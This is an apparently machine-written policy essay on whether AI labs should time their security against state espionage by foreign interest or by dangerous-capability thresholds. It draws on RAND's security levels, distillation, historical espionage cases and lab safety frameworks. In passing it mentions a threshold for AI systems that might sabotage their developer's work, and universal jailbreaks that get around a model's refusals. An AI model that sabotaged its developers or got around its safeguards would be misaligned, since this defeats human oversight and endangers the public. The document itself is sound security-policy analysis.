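# Whether State Espionage Reaches AI Labs Before Dangerous Capabilities Do, and What That Means for Security Schedules

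## What spies could take from an AI lab, and how its protection is measured

An AI lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence models at or near the frontier of capability. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foreign intelligence services have two reasons to steal from these companies. One is that their models are very valuable, both commercially and to a country's armed forces. The other is that a future model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and a stolen copy would carry none of the lab's restrictions.

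The two reasons may take effect in different years. Several labs have promised to strengthen their security as their models become more dangerous, so their upgrades are tied to the second reason. If spies act on the first, they may target a lab well before those upgrades are in place. Whether that matters depends partly on what they could steal.

### Weights, insights and outputs

The obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, which makes smuggling them out "non-trivial but possible". Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said a thief would get the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work,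 or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gave the field much of its vocabulary. It lists only two things that a thief with the weights would still need. One is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. The other is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model.

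A lab also loses control over how a stolen model is used. Labs train their models to refuse some requests, and they monitor customers for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company.

Stolen weights are of limited value to a thief. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee says was written in a hurry, Dave Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but few of the methods used to build it. A thief would also struggle to undercut the lab by selling access, for lack of chips and scale. And if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen one adds little. Banerjee's main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, since a lagging country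 could use it to catch up. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to shift from serving customers towards automating research inside the lab. If so, the most attractive model to steal will often be one the lab has not released.

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), but that price doesn't show how many queries a thief could run at once. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Running a model is less demanding than training one. Lawfare, a national security publication, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model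 on Huawei's processors and went back to American Nvidia chips, yet it answers users' queries on Huawei hardware. So a state short of the best chips could probably run a stolen model, but running enough copies to speed up a national research programme would be harder.

Spies could also take algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a better architecture or way of cleaning data, apply before or during a model's main training. Others refine the model afterwards or make the finished model cheaper to run. These insights can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Toner observed that an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as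 the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The value of a lab's methods is easiest to see in computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation required for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times per year (2^(12/8)), which they round to three. A country with a third of its rival's chips could in principle make up the difference with one year's worth of the rival's ideas.

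In practice it is harder, because an insight is useful only once somebody trains a model with it, and that takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made language models usable as assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. A country that stole it before publication would have gained no model, but it would have had a way to improve every language model it went on to train. Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated, while a good insight can improve several generations of models unless rivals rediscover it first. Some insights provide an advantage for weeks and others for years.

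Third, spies could copy a model's capabilities through its outputs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models, as Google does to make its cheap Gemini Flash models. A rival can do it too, as a customer, though this generally breaches the lab's terms of service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses for the stronger model. A developer can collect its answers as training data, extract the step-by-step reasoning behind them, have it clean up an existing dataset, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts to steer further training. Defences around the weights do not stop any of this, because none of it requires access to them. The work also runs on American infrastructure, which leaves the rival's own scarce chips free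 for other jobs.

How much the taker gains from distillation is disputed. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3.4%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy reached between 12% and 16% with worked solutions and 11% with final answers only. The worked reasoning therefore helped greatly on easy problems but little on hard ones, at least for a model this small. A national champion would train a far larger model, for which the pattern may not hold. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training a frontier-scale model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

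Toner thinks distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training but not steal a whole model, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep pace. The NSA, CISA and FBI later gave it a much larger role, describing it in a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns as the core of those firms' development strategy.

### RAND's five attackers and five defences

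How well a lab protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. These fall into nine categories, from breaking into software and stealing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers and entering the building. The list also includes distillation. The experts then scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of operation, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). For each class, RAND assembled a matching set of defences, called a security level (SL1 to SL5).

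| Class of operation | Roughly comparable to | What the matching security level means |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
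| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

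Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 is ordinary good practice done thoroughly, with the weights kept on servers and never on laptops. SL3 adds protection against a dishonest employee. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At SL5, the weights, except those in production use, stay on a network with no outside connection. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one complete route to the weights, such as one through a forgotten second copy.

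The last two rows of the table, OC4 and OC5, differ partly in the attackers' ability, since many foreign intelligence agencies can manage an OC4 operation but could never mount an OC5 one. The strongest states can do both, and for them the difference is how much priority they give an operation. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful that such a state most wants to succeed. A lab therefore moves from the fourth row to the fifth when it becomes one of that state's top priorities. The speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, defined SL5 the same way: "you are the priority target of a nation state cyber effort".

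RAND's scale therefore already includes attacker interest, meaning how high a priority a state gives to obtaining a lab's models or secrets. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 depends largely on how badly China or Russia wants what it has. The levels are not defined by how dangerous a model is. RAND designed them to fit labs' policies, which match safeguards to capabilities, but stressed that they do not imply how much security any given model requires.

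RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from a belief that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to a belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 matter most for state espionage, so anyone who says that a lab "needs SL5" is relying on contested expert judgement. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Specialists still give government help high priority, and the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance.

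### Extending the scale to know-how

The 2024 scheme covers weights only. In July 2026 RAND extended it to algorithmic insights, keeping the same five classes of attacker and adding a second scale of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with a panel of 20 experts to identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from the earlier list, but six are specific to insights, such as former employees, people coaxed into saying too much, and somebody reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, and they judged several routes, such as exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, feasible even for amateurs.

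A lab cannot confine an idea that fifty colleagues use every day to one monitored location, as it can a file of several terabytes. RAND's main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines ever hold a complete set. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically, so that even a planted employee reaches only one domain. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, remote work on the protected insights ends, and staff may have to live on site.

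Researchers make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these measures hinder the research they are meant to protect. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefit of the high security levels justified the burden in a particular organisation. They did not really dispute that those levels were necessary against states, or that they were burdensome.

RAND's framework is conditional, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and describes what a lab would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a given insight against a given attacker. They leave it to the labs to decide which insights deserve protection, because the answer depends on an insight's potential for harm, the chance that others will discover it independently, the state of competition, and broader views about how fast AI should advance. In one of their examples, the choice depends on what the attacker wants.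 A lab might reasonably pursue level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights, they write, if it judges adversaries more likely to target the weights.

### Two dates

Most discussion of when labs should reach these levels starts from dangerous-capability thresholds. A lab sets each threshold in advance, at the level of ability where a model could add seriously to catastrophic harm and stronger safeguards are required. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach in their draft standard for SL5, which protects "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds the lab chooses.

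Let I be the date when a capable state starts trying in earnest to steal from a lab, D the date when a successful theft would be catastrophic, and L the lead time between deciding on a security measure and having it work. A lab that wants to be ready for dangerous capabilities follows a threshold schedule and must begin the measure by D − L. A lab that wants to be ready for serious state attackers follows an interest schedule and must begin by I − L. For a new password policy, L is a few weeks and the distinction hardly matters. For shielded buildings and redesigned chips, L is years, so a lab has to commit long before either date is certain.

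Suppose an isolated facility takes three years to build, serious state attacks begin in 2027, and theft becomes catastrophic in 2030. Under the threshold schedule, the lab starts building in 2027 and finishes in 2030. During those three years, the exposure period D − I, a capable state wants an asset that the lab has not protected against it. To avoid this exposure under an interest schedule, the lab would have to start building in 2024.

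The deadline for security depends on what the defender wants to prevent. A defender who wants to prevent any serious loss to a state has to be ready by I. A defender who cares only about catastrophe can argue for D, because stealing a harmless model does not give a state a dangerous one. That argument is sound if an early theft doesn't help the state later, but it might. An insight stolen in 2027 can go into a model that crosses the threshold in 2030, and RAND notes that advanced intruders typically remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

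## The case for timing security by the attackers' interest

The simplest reason to time security by the attackers' interest is that states want AI models for their usefulness, and the models became useful long before they were widely considered dangerous. Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made this case in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, when GPT-3 was still the standard example of a large language model. Ladish then worked on Anthropic's security team, and Heim worked at GovAI, a research group on AI governance. They gave three reasons to expect states to target the labs.

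One reason states might target AI labs was near-term military use. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and others were already acting as if AI would soon improve their drones, submarine detection and hacking tools. Ladish and Heim thought China might want a model like GPT-3 for automated propaganda, which they said it had already aimed at Taiwan's 2018 elections. Another reason was intellectual property. Investors had put $216.6 billion into AI companies, and industrial espionage is attractive when the victim can't easily detect or punish it.

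The reason that worried them most was belief in the strategic importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Generals and spies can read the same books that persuaded AI researchers to take AGI seriously, and they may fear that a rival will build it first, as governments once feared with nuclear weapons.

None of these reasons depends on the model being able to help cause a catastrophe. The military reason comes closest, because a model good enough for a state to use for hacking may also be near the lab's own threshold for cyberattack capability.

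Ladish and Heim qualified this argument in two ways. States act on their own perception of what is strategic, so they may pursue a capability that has no strategic benefit or overlook one that has plenty. Spies might also ignore the AGI labs altogether if their governments did not see AGI as strategic, perhaps because it seemed too far off. Ladish and Heim doubted that this would last, since the labs would build more useful products on the way to AGI, and some of those would be relevant to state interests.

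A security schedule based on attackers' interest is hard to set in practice because it always depends on a guess about what they believe. A lab can test what its own model can do, but it has no comparable test for what officials in Beijing think of the model.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The most forceful version of the argument is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI around 2027 and thought the labs' security was about as good as a random startup's. He set different deadlines for protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies.

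Algorithmic insights needed the strongest protection immediately, years before weights did. The labs were then developing methods to go beyond simply training larger models on more text, and every later training run would use them. Aschenbrenner guessed that these methods could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

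He thought weights mattered less for the time being, because stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. But he also thought securing weights against a state would take many years and require new hardware, redesigned clusters and repeated rounds of testing. A lab expecting AGI in three or four years therefore had to start immediately.

Aschenbrenner also gave the clearest statement of an interest schedule. He thought the Chinese leadership did not yet believe in AGI and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. In his view, American labs "only" had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified. They would need to upgrade at once to resist ordinary economic espionage, which he believed private companies could manage, and then adopt much harsher measures over a couple of years with government help. He expected gradual tightening to slow research less than imposing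 strict security all at once.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That window, from June 2025 to June 2026, has closed, and nobody has publicly shown that such a leak took place. In the comments on *How did Leo do* (2026), a March review of his predictions, one reader objected that China had not waged a state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets, and suggested that distillation might be cheaper. Another replied that it wasn't obvious there should be enough evidence yet.

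In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish compared leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency with publicly disclosed attacks. Most of the targets had never been publicly reported. If Chinese operations are similar, a successful theft of algorithmic secrets could easily stay hidden for two years. But that also means the absence of a known theft can never prove the forecast wrong.

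China's progress in AI doesn't show whether the country stole the labs' methods, either. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written partly with AI, counts the prediction that open models would fade as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It puts the leading Chinese open models about three to six months behind the frontier. A country that had stolen the labs' methods might well be in that position, but so might one that had relied on published research, distillation and its own engineers. The forecast of theft is unconfirmed, and may remain so until a prosecution or a defector supplies the details.

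### Later versions

By 2025 some advocates treated serious state interest as already present. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) wrote that labs were "already operating as strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services". He compared the years it takes to build secure data centres and protected supply chains with the months it takes for AI models to improve. On that comparison, every day of delay leaves important research exposed.

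Arnold's remedy does not quite follow from his premises, which were about who wants a model. He proposed three tiers of regulation based on a model's abilities, such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and potential for both civilian and military use. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, but if rival intelligence services already target the labs, they may want the methods behind a low-risk model just as much. The state-enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms in his middle tier would help, but a model's abilities would still determine whether it applied.

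*America's Endangered AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Heiding and Inglis (2026), argues that training clusters and stores of model weights concentrate so much economic and strategic value that foreign services will find them especially attractive to steal from or sabotage. Its precedents come from ordinary industry. Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from the Canadian telecoms company Nortel in 2004. In 2011 the Chinese firm Sinovel stole wind-turbine software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Sinovel later sold turbines running the stolen software to the United States.

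These are useful cases because nobody could cause a catastrophe with wind-turbine software. The thieves wanted it because it was worth money.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Capable intelligence services try to take things of great economic, military or strategic value.
2. Frontier AI acquires that value before any model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold.
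3. A theft cannot be undone.
4. Protection against a capable state takes years to build.
5. So the date when states become interested, and not the date when models become dangerous, determines when a lab must start hardening.

The argument also assumes that what a state steals before the threshold is worth protecting, though its advocates don't always say so. The choice between the two schedules depends on this assumption. The fact that hardening is slow doesn't support it, because slow hardening is a reason to start earlier under either schedule.

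In his 2024 talk, Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights and crucial intellectual property from AI companies, but that the models of the time were not consequential enough for this to be catastrophic. Aschenbrenner was likewise unconcerned about the theft of GPT-4. These two leading advocates of early security argue for protecting weights early mostly because the security work takes a long time, and a defender of threshold schedules could accept nearly everything they say about weights. The two sides do disagree about algorithmic insights, because an insight stolen early could still be useful in a later and more dangerous model.

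The claim that value attracts spies is empirical, and later evidence supports it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes how foreign developers have copied frontier models' outputs to train cheaper rivals. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, though a false identity doesn't show that a state sent the applicant.

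The wind turbine and telephone equipment cases show that a technology can attract thieves because it is valuable, even if it poses no catastrophic danger. Whether AI models become valuable enough to steal before they become dangerous is an empirical question that these cases can't answer. Answering it would require comparing the dates of serious state attempts with the dates when labs judged that their models had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

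A theft of files is practically impossible to undo, since no lab can recall a copy. But Banerjee's point about freely downloadable models weakens this argument as it applies to weights, since the thief's advantage may last only months.

The main evidence that hardening is slow comes from expert judgement and the labs' own record. Ladish concluded from RAND's work that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he hoped to be proved wrong. At the time, he guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reported that security reviews had put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. If the two scales are comparable, the labs improved very little in almost three years. That could mean that hardening is slow, or that the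 companies did not try very hard.

### Atomic espionage

The oldest precedent is the Soviet effort to learn the secrets of the atomic bomb. Soviet researchers first heard about American and German progress in nuclear work from a 1940 New York Times article, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's research. In September 1941, almost four years before the first atomic test, a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb.

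The Soviets had assumed that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Secret reports from spies changed that well before the bomb was built, as Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies*, and led the Kremlin to take a greater interest in its own nuclear scientists.

But Soviet intelligence was after the bomb. Uranium research had little other value to a country fighting for survival, and the Soviets became interested when they learned that their allies and Germany were racing to build an enormously powerful weapon. The case is good evidence that attackers can become interested before a dangerous capability exists, but poor evidence that they are drawn by ordinary value before they are drawn by danger, because the Soviets valued the research for the weapon they expected it to produce.

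A better parallel comes from the decade before. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, explains that Soviet intelligence set up large stations in the United States after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1933. The Soviets mostly wanted industrial secrets, so that their factories would not have to reinvent what Western firms already had. When priorities shifted to atomic work, part of this network was ready. Harry Gold was already a courier for industrial sources before he collected the physicist Klaus Fuchs's information about the bomb. Julius Rosenberg, who ran an industrial and scientific spy ring, found the Soviets an engineer at one of the bomb project's main contractors.

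Early espionage may matter regardless of what the spies take at first. A foreign intelligence service that seeks commercial secrets acquires couriers, informants and knowledge of its target, which it can later use for something worse. If an AI lab tolerates ordinary industrial espionage for a few years, a foreign service may be well established there by the time the lab's models become dangerous.

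The Soviet case also supports Ladish and Heim's warning about perception. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the reports he received in 1941 were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Stalin approved only a small bomb programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had to plead with Beria for more support, according to the Wilson Center. Stalin committed fully only after Hiroshima, when he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

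It is hard to pick a single date when Moscow became interested. In early 1942 it told its New York station to make the uranium bomb a leading priority, but the political leadership did not commit the country's resources until more than three years later. The earlier date is the one that matters to a defender, because collecting secrets takes few resources and an intelligence service may do it while political leaders still have doubts. However, leaders with doubts may withhold the money and people needed for the largest operations, which are the ones that call for SL5.

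Despite its early interest, the KGB had what Haynes calls barren years in the American project from 1941 to 1943 (he uses the agency's later name). Robert Oppenheimer rebuffed its approaches. The physicist Joseph Weinberg lost his place on the project after the FBI bugged a Communist organiser's house and overheard him offering help. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, lost a source in Chicago when the US Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. The breakthroughs came in 1944, after Fuchs arrived with a British delegation and the young physicist Theodore Hall sought out Soviet intelligence on his own initiative.

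Counterintelligence at the Manhattan Project worked for a while, then failed against committed insiders. The project had army security officers, FBI surveillance and wartime powers, and an AI company has none of these.

Atomic espionage saved the Soviets less time than its fame suggests. They tested a bomb in August 1949, and Holloway's best estimate is that they could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. They already had excellent physicists who could make good use of what the spies brought. They also needed an enormous industry, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project. Algorithmic insights are the closest match for the information Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviets among the things a spy could take from an AI lab, because a state that stole them would still have to do the engineering.

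Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period. In late 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Early the next year a German physicist wrongly concluded that it could not, and the German project turned to heavy water. In Aschenbrenner's account, withholding one result led the Germans to pursue the wrong approach. This supports protecting insights early, when doing so can be as simple as not publishing a paper. It is weaker evidence about espionage, because the Germans never tried to steal the measurements.

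### The drone campaign

Ladish and Heim took a more recent precedent from a list compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By this account, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.

The number seems to be a mistake. Muehlhauser's list cited Pasternack's 2013 article in Motherboard, which reported 261 attacks, 123 of them against American drone companies. TahawulTech's *Chinese malware targets US drones* confirms that the figure is a count of attacks. The security firm FireEye had logged them against its own customers in 2012, and one company could appear many times. The New York Times' *Hacking U.S. Secrets, China Pushes for Drones* (2013) reported that "at least 20" defence contractors were targeted, which is still a serious campaign but a much smaller one.

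The attackers' methods were crude. They emailed documents containing malware to named employees and changed the malware only when they had to. *China's Two Year Campaign to Hack American UAS Technology* (UAS Vision) reports that they began with large contractors and then targeted drone specialists, and that an American official confirmed the theft of drone technology. Another security company traced members of the hacking group to a Chinese army building outside Shanghai. China denied approving any hacking.

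Here the link between value and espionage is strong. China was building up its own drone industry, the United States had a clear lead, and hackers went after the firms that held it. The case is weaker evidence about whether espionage comes before dangerous capabilities. American drones were already flying military missions, so the technology's value was obvious, and as with the bomb, what made it valuable to an army also made it dangerous. We can't infer from this case how early an intelligence service would pursue a technology whose military use was still speculative, as GPT-3's roughly was in 2022.

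It is also unclear how much China gained. FireEye believed the attacks had largely succeeded, but Motherboard noted that nobody knew how much access the hackers had obtained. Several Chinese drones looked like copies of American ones, and one resembling the Reaper sold for about $1 million, compared with $30 million for the original. Yet a Chinese engineer rated his country's drone automation at five or six out of ten, and engines remained a problem. Even if the hackers did steal designs, China still had much engineering left to do.

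### The missing failures

Heiding and Inglis also cite researchers at Harvard and Berkeley who catalogued more than 300 serious incidents between 1995 and 2024 in which Chinese actors spied on computer networks or stole intellectual property. They write that the United States failed to protect its technology every time, and conclude that policymakers should expect adversaries to probe AI systems with "the same intensity and success".

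The second half of that does not follow, because in a catalogue that includes only thefts, the defence will have failed in every case. To estimate how likely a capable service is to go after a valuable technology, and how often it succeeds, we would also need to count failed attempts and valuable technologies that nobody tried to steal. Haynes can describe the barren years only because evidence about both sides' operations eventually came out. Most companies that repel a spy have no reason to announce it, and many never notice.

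Aschenbrenner mentions a possible counterexample. An employee at a quantitative trading firm could give away its most profitable ideas in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets. Their security may be good, or foreign governments may have little use for a trading strategy. If the second explanation is right, commercial value alone is not enough to attract state espionage, and a state must also have its own use for the secret.

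Successful thefts that nobody detected are also missing, which biases the evidence in the other direction. This affects timing most. FireEye noticed the drone campaign in March 2012, but Motherboard dates the first malicious emails to 2011, and those were unsophisticated attacks on defence companies that had hired a security firm to look for them. A lab that waits for a confirmed case before concluding that states are interested will probably learn of their interest late.

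## The case for timing security by dangerous capabilities

A lab can test its own models' abilities, so if it times its security by them, it doesn't have to guess what foreign spies want. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that tie stronger protection to thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Which abilities trigger which protections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets four thresholds. One concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work, and the other three call for protection against theft. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

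| A model can | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends to the industry against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
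| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Complete research projects on much stronger security | Security roughly at SL4, enough that even teams backed by top-tier states gain little from theft, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that Anthropic first activated for its model Claude Opus 4.

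The right-hand column contains recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused to build better protection and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay its own work in some cases, for instance if it reaches the third threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

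So the policy covers protection against states only at the higher thresholds, and only as a recommendation and a research project. The recommended level, SL4, is also lower than one might expect. It is meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, but a model that could automate a country's AI research would probably attract a top-priority operation, which SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic leaves some room for a higher level, since it says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are outside any credible safety regime.

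*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that none of the thresholds concerns hacking. A model at Anthropic could therefore become much better at hacking, one of the abilities an intelligence service would most like to have, without triggering stronger protection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

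OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers hacking and has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls, but the framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical rating. The basic rule does not specify a class of attacker. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, so their judgement largely determines whether a model must be protected against a state.

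The third framework is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. It calls for Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, a list that does not include states. An earlier version, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that February, recommended particularly strong security for models that could speed up AI research. The company presents its levels as a minimum for the whole field and says its own practice may exceed them in some respects.

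### Why states are out of scope

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it does not plan to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, excluded two groups of outside attackers from the ASL-3 security standard: state programmes that specifically target the company, and roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody has yet fixed.

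The August 2026 risk report is consistent with this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic described both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use such new methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer yet has good enough security against them, and that it is spending heavily to change that.

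These attackers were excluded because tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning is easiest to follow for the first threshold in the table. A state with a weapons programme can already make known chemical and biological agents, so a model that could teach an undergraduate to make them would add little to the state's ability. A model that could help design new agents might add a lot even for a state, which is why Anthropic's recommendation rises to SL4 at that point. Mowshowitz objects that making a task much easier matters even for groups that can already do it.

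Anthropic excluded some insiders from the threats its security standard covers, on similar grounds. Until May 2025 the standard left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 then left out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic explained that its main worry about biological weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much.

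This reasoning is sound for the one kind of harm it considers, but it leaves out others. If an employee copied the weights for a foreign government, the risk of a biological attack by amateurs would hardly change, but the government would have the model and could use it for whatever it wanted.

Anthropic had earlier applied the same logic to distillation. In October 2024 it removed the commitment to defend against distillation from the standard for its less capable models, because those models had not reached a potentially harmful threshold. Removing it would have been strange under a schedule based on attackers' interest, since distillation transfers a model's commercial value whether or not the model is dangerous.

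### The reasons for using thresholds

The main argument is that security costs money and slows people down, so a lab should spend most where a theft would do the most harm. Google DeepMind says a tiered approach balances reducing risks against "fostering access and innovation". A lab that defended every model against the Chinese or Russian intelligence services would spend heavily on models whose theft might lose it some customers but endanger nobody.

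A threshold also helps people who disagree about AI risk agree on a rule. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described such rules as if-then commitments: if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in thirty years can both support the rule, because it requires little until the condition is met. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, was such a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

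Such a promise can also push a large company to act. Anthropic says its policy worked as a "forcing function" for the ASL-3 protections, which required many departments to coordinate. A vague worry about spies would probably not have had the same effect on engineers with products to ship.

Outsiders can check whether a model has reached a capability threshold more easily than they can check an estimate of foreign interest. A lab can publish test results or let reviewers see them, whereas the best evidence about what a foreign service wants is usually classified. This matters for regulation too, since the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed going further, with developers testing for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publishing what they find and answering to a government agency.

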